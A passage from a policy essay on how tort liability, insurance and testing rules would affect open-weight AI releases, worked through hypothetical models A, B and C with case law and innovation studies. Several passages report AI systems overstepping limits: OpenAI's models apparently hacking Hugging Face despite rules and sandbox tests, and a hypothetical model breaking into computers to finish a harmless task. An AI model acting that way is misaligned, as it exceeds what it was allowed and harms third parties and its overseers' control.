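How soon a foreign company could release a comparable model also depends on what American companies publish. A foreign company could download C, improve it and release the result within weeks. If C stayed private, the company would have to develop the same abilities itself or train its model on the outputs of the hosted version. Estimates of the foreign lag that assume American companies publish freely may therefore understate how much time deterrence would gain. Governments can slow foreign developers in other ways, such as export controls on advanced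 chips, but those would not deter American companies from publishing.

Liability could also reach American companies that host or adapt foreign models for customers. This might persuade them to choose safer models, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the weights directly.

### What defenders can do with a few months

Supporters of deterrence can reply that a delay has benefits beyond the harm it prevents while it lasts. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. If C's developer hosted the model, hospitals and power companies could use it this way for six months.

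Even modest preparation by defenders would greatly change the calculation. If the rival arrives after six months, $1.8 billion of expected harm remains. If the extra time let defenders reduce that harm by a tenth, keeping C private would avert another $180 million, or $380 million in total. Keeping C private would then be worthwhile even if the rival replaced only half of C's later benefits.

But defenders may not be able to use the extra time, or may not bother. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a hospital with old equipment may take years to install the fix. Vaccines also take years, as Amodei argued in his statement on open weights, so a few months would do little to prepare for a new virus. Bengio and colleagues report that there is little concrete evidence on whether most measures to make society more resilient to AI are effective. The time available is also getting shorter,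 if AISI's estimates are right.

Some defenders need open weights, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run an open model on their own computers, adapt it and respond faster to an attack. Releasing the weights to defenders first would reduce the conflict, but the developer would have to decide whom to trust, and small organisations would probably be left out.

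When an open model catches up, it may also be cheaper for attackers to use. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Defenders would benefit from the lower prices too. The argument from preparation is much more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological ones, and it depends on someone paying for the preparations.

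### Causation when other models would have served

Courts can already take substitutes into account through the "but-for" test, under which victims seeking damages must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. Suppose criminals use C to attack a power grid three years after its release. C's developer could argue that the criminals would otherwise have used the foreign model, which was just as good and had been available for two and a half years.

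If courts accepted this argument, the developer would be liable only for attacks in the first six months, before the foreign model appeared. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay in full would expect to pay $200 million, the harm its release added. It would still host C rather than publish it, because publishing would earn it only $50 million. The developer of B, facing a similar rival, would expect to pay $6 million instead of $60 million. It would publish B for the $20 million gain, so the test would remove the collateral deterrence that strict liability otherwise causes.

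The same discount makes it harder to deter a developer that cannot pay in full. With $5 billion in assets, C's developer would expect to lose only $2.5 million of its own money. Compulsory insurance of $10 billion, which was enough to deter the developer when there was no rival, would add a fair premium of $5 million, and the developer would still publish. To deter it, the law would have to require more than $95 billion of cover.

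Courts would also struggle to apply the test accurately. A judge or jury would have to decide what unknown criminals would have done without C, which might depend on whether they could have got another model to work. Tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss could help, if experts compared the models properly. But civil courts usually decide such questions on the balance of probabilities, so victims would recover everything if there were a 60% chance that the attack would have failed without C, and nothing if the chance were 40%.

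A court might also reject the argument altogether. If a man shoots someone who would have died an hour later from another person's poison, judges still hold him responsible for the death. Victims could compare C to the gun, because the criminals used C and not the foreign model. C's developer and B's developer would then each be responsible for all five years of harm.

The but-for test fails when several developers publish equivalent models. Suppose a second American company plans to publish a model as dangerous as C on the same day. Whichever model the criminals use, its developer can say that they would otherwise have used the other one. Applied literally, the test would excuse both companies. Each company's release would add no risk given the other's, but together they would create $2 billion of expected harm.

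Courts have sometimes relaxed the test to avoid this kind of result. In *Anderson v Minneapolis, St Paul & Sault Ste Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire before it reached the plaintiff's land. The Supreme Court of Minnesota held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire might have burned the property anyway. The analogy with C is imperfect because both fires reached the land, whereas the criminals used only one model. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction, and nobody could prove whose shot hit the plaintiff. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could show that he was not responsible. This rule could help victims who know that the attackers used one of two models but not which one.

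To deter dangerous releases, it makes sense to ignore a substitute that the same rule could also have kept private. If both American companies expected to pay damages and had the money to do so, both would host their models and the $2 billion of expected harm would disappear. But making C's developer pay would not keep a foreign model off the internet if no court can reach it. The but-for test treats these two cases the same. A court that excused C's developer because of the foreign model would be right about the effect of C's release. A court that excused it because of the other American model would let each developer use the other's dangerous release to justify its own.

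## Harmless releases and safety testing that liability may also deter

Even if courts allowed for substitutes perfectly, liability aimed at C could discourage A, a release that almost nobody wants to stop. Under strict liability, A's developer publishes, but it gains only $3 million more than it would by hosting the model. If mistaken verdicts, legal fees or other side effects of liability would cost it more than that, it will host the model instead, and society will lose $203 million on balance.

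### Mistaken verdicts

After a $400 billion attack on a power grid, investigators might wrongly conclude that the criminals had used A when they had used another company's model. If that company had gone bankrupt, the victims would have a strong reason to look for another defendant. A verdict against A's developer could take all of its $5 billion, so even a chance of about one in 1,700 of such a verdict would cancel out the spare $3 million. Mistakes in the developer's favour cannot make up for this, because they save it at most the $2 million it would otherwise expect to pay. A laboratory with only $1 million would have far less to lose, so the fear of a mistaken verdict is greatest for the developers that could best compensate genuine victims.

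Courts may be especially likely to err against new technology. Viscusi (2012) reports in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to sales, which he considers consistent with courts disliking novel technologies. The costs may instead be high because those industries cause more injuries. But Galasso and Luo (2024) describe in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* an earlier experiment in which Viscusi found that judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average.

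Changing the level of damages would not solve this problem. With a cap of $100 million, A's developer could tolerate a 3% chance of a mistaken verdict, but C's developer would publish because it would expect to pay only $500,000. A's developer needs a court that can tell which model the criminals used.

### The cost of winning

A developer can also lose money on lawsuits it wins. In the 1980s, DuPont supplied a polymer to Vitek, a company that made jaw implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer. After the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019 draft) reports that DuPont won every case that went to trial, but that this took ten years and cost over $40 million.

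If A's developer thought it had an 8% chance of facing similar litigation, its expected legal fees would be $3.2 million, and it would host the model. Under negligence, it could accept a chance of litigation of up to 12.5%, because a careful developer would expect to owe no damages. However, its lawyers would have to prove that it had been careful, which could make each case more expensive.

Lower damages would attract fewer weak claims but would not reduce the cost of defending against the rest. Reducing that cost requires procedural changes, such as having judges dismiss weak cases early. Making losing claimants pay the developer's costs would also help, but it would deter victims who have a good case but poor evidence.

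### Insurers that treat all models alike

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced three optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from liability policies. The product liability clause, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury and property damage arising from any model that learns from data and can create content or responses. That definition includes both A and C, and hosted models as well as open ones.

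AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*, which cites the Financial Times. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a Berkley exclusion that applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar exclusions will spread to other kinds of policy, including the errors and omissions insurance that technology companies buy against claims for faulty work.

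It is less clear how many policies now contain these clauses. A co-founder of Testudo, quoted in Independent Agent, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells replacement cover. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) still described insurers as preparing to adopt them. Meanwhile, leading cyber insurers have added explicit cover for AI, although often with low limits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, has called for a more nuanced approach than broad exclusions, as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

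Specialist insurance has so far been little help to developers. Testudo planned at first to insure only businesses that use AI, not companies that develop or modify the underlying models. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Testudo's chief executive told the newspaper that the multibillion-dollar cover the largest AI companies want does not exist.

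These exclusions alone would not stop A, because its developer has $5 billion and could itself pay for the $100 million of harm A might do. They would matter if the law made insurance a condition of release. The developer would then need $100 million of cover, twice Munich Re's limit, and might have to host A instead of releasing its weights, even though A is harmless, because nobody would insure it. This is a problem for the deterrence reply, since compulsory insurance is one of the few measures that would deter C. Exclusions could also reduce the benefits of A, because a small company's own policy might no longer cover a product it built on A.

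Insurers could probably afford to cover A. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an executive at Aon, another broker, told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. A could cause at most a quarter of that $400 million loss, while C could cause a thousand times as much damage as A. An insurer that excludes both either fails to tell them apart or has decided that doing so isn't worth the trouble.

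Calibrating insurance to each model's risk would solve most of this problem. Lawmakers could exempt models like A from compulsory insurance, or accept the developer's own assets instead. Insurers could also distinguish between models if they had good evidence about them. According to Hindustan Times, insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to an audit of the technology.

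### Hosting sites and other suppliers

A developer may depend on other companies to distribute its weights or rent it computers, and they could withdraw even if the developer is willing to take the risk. Galasso and Luo's 2019 draft explains why with a simple economic model in which a supplier sells the same input to a small, risky market and a large, safe one. If the risky market brings moderate liability, the supplier raises its price there. If the expected liability on each sale exceeds the most any customer would pay, the supplier sells only to the safe market.

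A site that hosts thousands of models is in a similar position. Suppose it earns $10,000 from hosting A and sees a one in 1,000 chance of spending $40 million on lawsuits. Its expected legal costs would be $40,000, more than it earns from A, so it would remove A. Unlike an implant maker looking for a new polymer, A's developer could easily put the files on another site or its own servers. The developer would have a serious problem only if most sites removed A.

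Legislators can fix this by exempting hosting sites from liability, as the US Congress did in 1998 for companies that supplied materials for implants but took no part in designing or making them. This would do little to weaken the deterrence of C, since C's developer would remain liable. But the exemption should not cover a site that knows a model is dangerous and keeps distributing it.

### What studies of innovation imply for open weights

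Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured how innovation in medical implants changed after lawsuits over Vitek's products frightened polymer suppliers. They compared American patents for implants with those for other medical devices, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They excluded jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the litigation, to isolate its effect on the rest of the industry.

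The 2019 draft covers patents that companies applied for between 1985 and 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting of other devices. American companies' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This makes falling demand for implants a less likely cause. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not fall significantly, even at DuPont. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not subtract the value of any injuries avoided.

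Like DuPont, A's developer supplies a general-purpose input, earns little from each use, and may be the richest company that victims can sue. The study suggests that if liability discouraged open releases, the damage might appear among the start-ups and researchers who build on open models, while developers' own research continued as before. The damage would then not show up in a survey of leading AI companies' research budgets.

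The 36% figure does not carry over to AI. DuPont could refuse to supply makers of permanent implants and still sell to carmakers, but an open-weight developer cannot refuse only its riskiest users. It also cannot raise the price of a model it gives away. It might therefore withdraw sooner than a polymer supplier would, and from all users. But many implant makers had no alternative supplier, while people who wanted A could use its hosted version or perhaps another open model.

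Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared liability costs with research and development spending at large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They found that at the average level of liability costs, research spending as a share of sales was 15% higher than it would have been without those costs. One explanation is that companies spend more on designing safer products. At very high liability costs, the relationship reversed. Viscusi later acknowledged that cause and effect were hard to separate in this work.

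This shows that liability need not reduce innovation, but open releases could still fall, because a developer could respond to liability by spending more on safety research and then hosting a model whose weights it had planned to publish. The manufacturers Viscusi and Moore studied could also pay their liability costs out of sales, whereas a free model has no sales. For A, the expected damages under strict liability are 40% of the developer's gain, and we can't tell from Viscusi and Moore's results whether that would count as moderate or very high.

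Galasso and Luo (2024) studied lawsuits against the makers of the products themselves, following 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit, it was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product in the same category. Its competitors in that category also slowed down, though by less. The effect did not spread to even closely related categories, and it disappeared soon after the litigation ended. The companies did not patent less, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

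Supporters of the deterrence reply could reasonably cite this as evidence that chilling can be narrow and temporary and can come with safer products. But the lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and A would be obsolete long before then. The result also depends on narrow product categories. An insurer or a jury can easily tell a heart valve from a hip joint, but may see all general-purpose models as alike.

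None of these studies measures the effect of liability on open-weight releases. Any figure for that effect is an extrapolation from industries where companies charge for their products and know roughly how customers will use them.

### Why Meta and OpenAI have held weights back

Developers' own explanations also provide some evidence, though it is weak. In August 2025, the essay in AI Frontiers described how Meta was moving away from open-source AI, which it had once called a way to "control our own destiny". Meta had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed, citing "novel safety concerns". OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because the model was less capable than the best closed ones, including its own GPT-5, which it released two days later without the weights.

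The essay does not attribute either company's decision to liability. It argues separately that uncertain liability discourages open releases, and it uses the companies' decisions to show how uncertainty about risk is making them cautious.

A company worried about liability might not say so, because future plaintiffs could quote an executive who said that a model was too likely to attract lawsuits. "Safety concerns" could include the fear of paying for an accident. The phrase could also make a commercial decision sound more responsible, since a company that keeps its best model closed can charge for it. Neither side can therefore count these decisions as examples of liability deterring a release. They do show that developers have reasons to withhold weights without any new law, so some releases that critics blame liability for preventing might not have happened anyway.

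### Test results as evidence against the developer

Ramakrishnan raises a different worry, that liability can deter a developer from finding out how dangerous its model is. Companies already have reasons not to look for faults in their products, because bad results can damage their reputation, and lawsuits add another. If a developer's tests show that its model can help people attack hospitals, victims can use the report to argue that the model caused their injuries and to show that the developer knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. The developer can point to its tests as proof that it was careful, but it may decide that the record would do it more harm than good.

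Ramakrishnan thinks this problem may be worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, where regulators can require tests or disclosure. He does not assume AI companies care only about money, but thinks it would be unwise to rely on them being much more selfless than other manufacturers.

A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe has a strong temptation to avoid testing. Suppose the developer in the examples does not know whether it has trained A or C. Under strict liability it would publish either one, because its limited assets make even C profitable, so a test that identified the model could not change its decision. If a jury might also award punitive damages because of the result, the developer would be better off not knowing. Compulsory insurance of $10 billion for C would change this, because publishing C would then be unprofitable and the insurer would want to see the result.

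A company that skips safety tests also gives plaintiffs something to use against it. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged him and that the company compressed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps to make it safe. The risk is greater for developers of open-weight models, because outsiders can test a model after its release and ask why the developer did not.

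These pressures probably ensure that developers run the tests everybody expects. They do much less to encourage developers to look for dangers nobody else has thought of, because a jury is unlikely to blame a developer for missing one. Such discoveries may matter most with a new technology.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would at best partly solve the problem, even though victims would not have to prove what the developer knew. Evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that the model can cause harm would become even more damaging, because a developer could no longer escape liability by showing that it had been careful.

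The lack of testing is also bad for A. Without test results, a developer cannot easily convince an insurer, court or hosting site that its model is harmless, so they are more likely to treat it like C.

### Protecting test results or requiring tests

One remedy is protected disclosure, which would let a developer report what it found without victims being able to use the report in court. Some evidence comes from medical devices. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration collected reports of problems with about 100 categories of device in a database it never made public. Galasso and Luo (2024) found that whether information was public significantly affected the likelihood of lawsuits, presumably because secret reports left lawyers with less to work with. Protection would therefore remove much of a developer's reason not to look for problems.

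Keeping safety test results out of court would also remove evidence that victims need. Under negligence, the best proof that publishing C was unreasonable might be the developer's own estimate of a one in 200 chance of catastrophe. If a court could not see that estimate, the developer could run the test, read the result and publish anyway. Protecting the results harms victims less under strict liability, because they do not have to prove carelessness, though they may still need the tests to show that the model caused the harm. Protection would also be hard to combine with Weil's punitive damages, since juries would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe without the developer's figures.

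A narrower rule could keep test results out of decisions about punitive damages but let victims use them to obtain compensation. This would reduce the developer's fear that testing will produce evidence against it. But it would also protect a developer that knew C was dangerous from the extra damages that might have deterred it from releasing C.

Compulsory outside testing avoids this trade-off because developers no longer choose whether to look for risks. Ramakrishnan argues that government bodies or neutral experts should have the power to make developers investigate and reduce their models' risks, because liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse. The AI Frontiers essay opposes expanding liability but accepts similar requirements if they prove necessary. Under its proposal, developers of the most advanced models would get an outside evaluation before release, share the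 findings with a government institute, and record why they decided to release the model. Supporters of liability could welcome the same tests, since the results would help courts and insurers distinguish A from C.

Outside evaluators still depend partly on the developer. They have less time with the model than the people who trained it, and a developer worried about lawsuits could answer their questions without volunteering its suspicions. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting what employees tell evaluators but still letting victims use the evaluators' report.

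Tests also cost money. An evaluation that used $1 million of computing, the smallest budget OpenAI imagined for an attacker in its study of gpt-oss, would cost as much as training A. The developer could afford that, but under strict liability it would host A if the tests and the delay cost more than $3 million. A government could pay for the tests or exempt weaker models, but to exempt them it would need a way to recognise a weak model before anyone had tested it.

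## Confining liability to dangerous capabilities

An ideal rule would deter a release when it adds more harm than benefit compared with the next-best way of releasing the model, counting everyone's gains and losses. Hosting is the next-best way to release A, B and C. The rule should therefore allow the publication of A, which adds $205 million of benefits and $2 million of expected harm, and deter the publication of C, which adds $550 million of benefits and $2 billion of expected harm.

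Whether the ideal rule would deter publishing B's weights depends on the developer's alternatives. Compared with hosting, publication brings $420 million of benefits and $60 million of harm, so B looks almost as easy a case as A. But the developer may have a better alternative than hosting. In the earlier example, giving the weights only to vetted researchers would earn the developer $4 million more than hosting and cause $1 million of expected harm. If this limited release also gave other people $370 million of the $400 million they would gain from full publication, publishing to everyone would add only $46 million of benefits and $59 million of harm, and the ideal rule would deter it.

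Courts and legislators cannot measure these amounts exactly. Any rule they adopt will stop some useful releases and allow some dangerous ones, so they have to decide which mistake they would rather make.

### Which mistake costs more

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer examined the same choice in free speech law in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). He called a chilling effect benign if the law discourages something it may properly punish, and invidious if it also discourages speech that the US Constitution protects. These correspond closely to intended and collateral deterrence. Because speakers know that courts make mistakes, some will keep quiet even when the law protects them. Reducing wrongful punishment usually means letting more wrongdoing go unpunished, and vice versa, so Schauer favoured rules that err towards protecting whichever interest is more valuable. American libel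 law errs towards protecting speech. A public official who sues a newspaper must prove that it knew a story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Some false stories go unpunished, but reporters have less reason to hold back true ones.

Schauer could rely on the First Amendment to rank speech above competing interests. A critic of liability who asks for the same generosity towards open weights has no comparable authority for ranking them above protection from blackouts and epidemics. The choice therefore has to depend on how bad each of the two mistakes would be.

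Suppose legislators know some new models are like B and others are like C, but cannot tell them apart. Stopping a model like B costs society $360 million, while allowing one like C costs $1.45 billion. Legislators should stop them all if more than about 20% are like C. If a foreign rival would publish an equivalent of each model after six months, stopping a model like B would cost only $54 million and allowing one like C only $100 million, and the threshold would rise to 35%.

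A developer that hosts a model can still publish it later but cannot undo an open release, which favours caution. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn against waiting for clear evidence of harm, and would allow open release only where credible evidence shows that developers and others can effectively reduce the risks. If a year of testing would reveal whether a model was like B or C, and benefits and harms accrued evenly over five years, delaying B would cost society $72 million. Waiting would then be worthwhile even if only 5% of the models were like C.

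However, a year's delay may reduce B's value by much more than a fifth. Open models improve within months, so few people may want B by the time the tests are over. The loss is also hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that few studies examine the economic effects of advanced open models, and they infer likely benefits from related work, such as an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. Legislators may also be slow to notice that a rule is too strict. A blackout that criminals caused with C would be widely reported, but nobody would notice the companies that were never founded because B stayed private.

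Irreversibility is a good reason to err towards caution when the possible harm is as large as C's, but a poor one when the worst case is A's $100 million, because publishing A by mistake would do society little harm. Lawmakers could therefore be strict about a few capabilities that might cause a catastrophe and lenient about everything else.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

The most direct proposal of this kind would apply strict liability only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, and negligence to other harm. It would extend a doctrine that began with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) lists six factors that American courts use to identify an abnormally dangerous activity: how likely harm is, how severe it would be, whether reasonable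 care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The last factor lets judges consider benefits, but only when they classify the activity. Once they have decided that blasting is abnormally dangerous, a contractor cannot escape liability by showing that a particular tunnel was worth the risk.

The doctrine covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a lorry full of dynamite explodes, the carrier pays for the damage even if it was careful, but if the lorry runs over a pedestrian, the victim has to prove negligence. C's developer could likewise be strictly liable if someone used the model to attack a power grid, but not if someone used it to write fraudulent invoices.

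In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil argues that frontier AI development belongs in this category because serious risks remain even when developers take reasonable care. OpenAI had trained its models to follow rules that forbade hacking and had tested them in an isolated environment. These precautions failed, though Weil does not think they were obviously careless. To win a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to prove what reasonable care requires, even though developers themselves cannot verify that a model will behave as they intend and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

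Henson compares AI with nuclear power, whose early developers also admitted that they did not fully understand the dangers. Her detailed example, though, is a tool for choosing which patients should receive extra care, and it favored White patients over Black ones. She argues that using it may count as an abnormally dangerous activity. The tool did serious harm, but a category wide enough to include it could also include many ordinary open models, perhaps even A.

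In a statement to the US Senate, the Legal Priorities Project, which later became the Institute for Law & AI, made a more specific proposal. It recommended strict liability when someone uses a company's AI in harmful attacks on critical infrastructure or with certain high-risk weapons. It also recommended strict liability for malicious use of stolen or openly published weights. Taken literally, this last recommendation would cover a petty fraud committed with A, so it would need to be limited to the same harms to keep the rule narrow.

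None of these proposals would deter C through strict liability alone, since its developer could pay only $5 billion of the $400 billion. Henson would add an insurance scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires every nuclear plant operator to buy insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute, up to a limit. Victims of the worst accidents have to prove only that the accident caused their losses.

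The act also caps total liability, which was meant to encourage investment in nuclear power. A similar cap could undermine the deterrent against publishing C. If C's developer bought $10 billion of cover and could never owe more than that, it would pay a fair premium of $50 million and risk none of its own assets. It would gain exactly $50 million by publishing, so it would have no financial reason to host the model instead. Without the cap, publishing would cost it $75 million.

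### Sellers, users and common activities

Courts would have difficulty applying the doctrine to open weights because they rarely extend it to those who sell or distribute dangerous things. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v Freedom Arms* (1985), a claim against a gun maker in which the Supreme Court of Oregon required the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself" rather than come from improper use. Porcaro describes the doctrine as covering activities that may stay seriously risky even when everyone takes reasonable care, but criminals who attack a power grid are not taking reasonable care.

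This difficulty does not arise in the break-in at Hugging Face because OpenAI was running its own models, like a contractor setting off its own dynamite. C's developer is more like the dynamite's manufacturer. Porcaro suggests that courts might hold both the user and the hosting provider liable, but an attacker who runs downloaded weights at home is both user and host. Weil supports a principle in bills introduced in Rhode Island and New York, under which a developer would be strictly liable if its AI did something that would be a tort if a human did it. But this would apply only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or was negligent. People who used C to attack the grid would intend the attack, so C's developer would not be liable under this principle.

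The best answer to *Burkett* is that guns are not comparable to a model as dangerous as C. Someone who buys a gun can usually hurt only a few people, and the police can try to take it away, whereas a group that downloads C could do $400 billion of damage, and nobody can take back every copy after publication. The distinction between inherent danger and misuse may also weaken as models act more independently. If an honest user gave an open model a harmless task and it broke into another company's computers to complete it, the danger would come from the model itself. Judges might still think this extends the doctrine too far, but legislatures can change the rule, as Ramakrishnan accepts.

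Another obstacle is that strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities may not apply to common ones. In the second edition of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, common usage was one of six factors for courts to weigh. In the third edition, common usage rules out this kind of strict liability. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers acquire them. He cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within 18 months. Developers might then escape strict liability because so many of them had released dangerous models.

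Supporters could reply that few companies publish such models, even if many people use them. That reply is not very convincing, because the third Restatement treats supplying electricity as common even though few companies do it. Henson would drop the common-usage factor and also the factor on suitability of location, which means little for a model that can run anywhere.

A better approach would keep the common-usage factor but apply it only to published weights. Publishing C would still add a great deal of danger if ten companies hosted models as capable as C but none had published the weights. If anyone could already download an equivalent, publishing C would add little danger, and strict liability would prevent little.

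Aviation offers a precedent for changing the rule over time. The law professor Bryan Choi notes, in DT Next's *Product liability*, that lawmakers imposed strict liability on flying in its early days. Most American states later returned to negligence for damage on the ground. A legislature could similarly treat an AI capability as abnormally dangerous only while it was rare. The comparison is imperfect, because aircraft also became much safer, whereas a copy of C would remain as capable as on the day of its release and could become less dangerous only if defences improved.

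### From e-mail to attacks on infrastructure

Even if lawmakers removed these obstacles, they would have to decide which capabilities to include. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that sends e-mail so efficiently that a criminal can infect many more computers with malware, a capability he thinks nobody could plausibly call abnormally dangerous. His example at the other extreme is a model that can carry out a long attack on infrastructure by itself, killing thousands or destroying billions of dollars of property. He then asks about models that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and models that can find them only in unsophisticated code.

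Suppose A's most dangerous ability is sending e-mail, B's is finding flaws in sophisticated code, and C's is attacking infrastructure by itself. The table shows what happens if strict liability starts at different points in this series. It assumes compulsory insurance of up to $10 billion at fair premiums, and courts that weigh risks and benefits correctly when applying negligence to everything else.

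| Least dangerous capability under strict liability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending e-mail efficiently | Publish | Host | Host |
| Finding flaws in unsophisticated code | Publish | Host | Host |
| Finding flaws in sophisticated code | Publish | Host | Host |
| Attacking infrastructure autonomously | Publish | Publish | Host |

Only the highest line produces the ideal result, and that depends partly on the abilities chosen for B. If B could attack a hospital by itself, strict liability would apply to it too, and the developer would host it rather than release its weights, even though its benefits are seven times its expected harm. Legislators can infer something about a model's possible harm from its capabilities, but very little about its benefit.

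Ramakrishnan sees no deep difference between the capabilities in the series. Some are riskier than others, and developers need a stronger justification for releasing those. Judges already consider this when they decide whether a release was negligent, so he thinks it would be clearer to do so openly than to hide the judgment in a definition. He also cites the law professor James Henderson, who argued that courts cannot resolve disputes consistently when the boundaries of strict liability are indeterminate. Open weights make the boundary even harder to draw, because a model that can do no more than find flaws at release may carry out whole attacks once someone adds the right software.

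The strongest reply is that a legislature or regulator could draw the line before the release, when a developer's lawyers could read it. Under negligence, a jury would decide whether B had been worth publishing only after criminals had done $3 billion of damage with it. The jurors would have to disregard that damage when estimating how risky the release had looked beforehand.

Rough categories also work well enough elsewhere in the law. Weil gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. The victim does not have to show that the tiger was more aggressive than others or that its cage was badly built. A rough line does little damage when it misclassifies a release whose benefits and harms are nearly equal, but far more when it imposes liability on a model that is much more useful than dangerous, so a short list of capabilities is safer than a long one.

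Lawmakers could instead make developers strictly liable only for dangerous capabilities that they knew about before release. This would resemble the traditional common-law rule for dog bites, under which owners are strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. But limiting developers' liability this way would reward them for not testing their models, so it would work only if the tests were compulsory.

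Legislators might make the list too short. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, warns that once "extraordinary" danger becomes a matter of policy, officials can classify activities they favour as ordinary and apply a lenient negligence rule that works as an economic subsidy. A company that wanted to publish C could lobby for a definition of "autonomous attack" that narrowly excluded it. Courts applying negligence could still examine the release, whatever the definition.

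### Capabilities that help defenders

A capability that is mainly useful to attackers today may become more useful to defenders. Ramakrishnan argues that if many people can already launch AI cyberattacks, publishing another powerful hacking model might enable a few more attacks but help defenders stop a larger number. He cites a 2024 statement from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that security experts generally think open security tools help defenders more than they help attackers, who will often obtain such tools anyway. He does not claim that the same is true of AI models, and calls the effect of open models on the balance between attack and defence an open empirical question.

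Strict liability handles this change badly. Suppose that publishing C's weights still caused $2 billion of expected harm but also let hospitals and power companies prevent $1.6 billion of damage from other attacks. The net harm would be $400 million, less than the $550 million of other benefits, so publishing C would now be worthwhile. A strictly liable developer that had to insure or pay for the whole harm would still host C rather than publish its weights, because C's victims could sue the developer, while the people C had protected would owe it nothing. Even if a court subtracted the damage criminals would have done with other models, it would not credit the developer for the attacks that defenders had used C to prevent.

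Supporters of strict liability can answer that defenders may not need published weights. If defenders could prevent $1.2 billion of that damage by using a hosted version of C, publishing the weights would add only $400 million of protection. The release would add $1.6 billion of net harm, so keeping the weights private would be right. This answer is weaker for organisations that cannot send sensitive data to another company's servers or that a developer's vetting would exclude.

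Legislators could also update the list of capabilities, but they may act too slowly when the balance shifts within months. They could set an expiry date for each capability, so that strict liability would end unless someone showed that it was still needed. The date would depend on the threat. Programmers protect their software every day by finding flaws in its code. Ramakrishnan agrees that one could plausibly call the ability to design new pathogens autonomously abnormally dangerous. Few people have a legitimate use for a model with that ability, and vaccines take years to develop, so strict liability for it would be less likely to keep useful tools from defenders.

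### Dismissing weak negligence claims early

Ramakrishnan would instead rely on negligence and have judges dismiss many weak claims before trial. A judge can do this by ruling that the developer owed no duty of care or, if it did, that no reasonable jury could find that it breached that duty or caused the harm.

He gives the example of an eye-catching display beside a road. The business might foresee that it would distract some drivers, but before a jury can decide whether the business should pay for their accidents, a judge considers whether allowing such claims would be good public policy. Courts have taken a similar approach to parts that other companies build into their products. In *O'Neil v Crane* (2012), the Supreme Court of California refused to make manufacturers of sound parts liable for hazards in other companies' products used with them, partly because it doubted they could insure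 against unknowable risks. By analogy, a judge could dismiss a claim against A's developer if a hospital had fine-tuned the model badly.

This would help A's developer considerably. If early dismissal reduced the cost of litigation like DuPont's from $40 million to $2 million, an 8% chance of such litigation would have an expected cost of $160,000 instead of $3.2 million.

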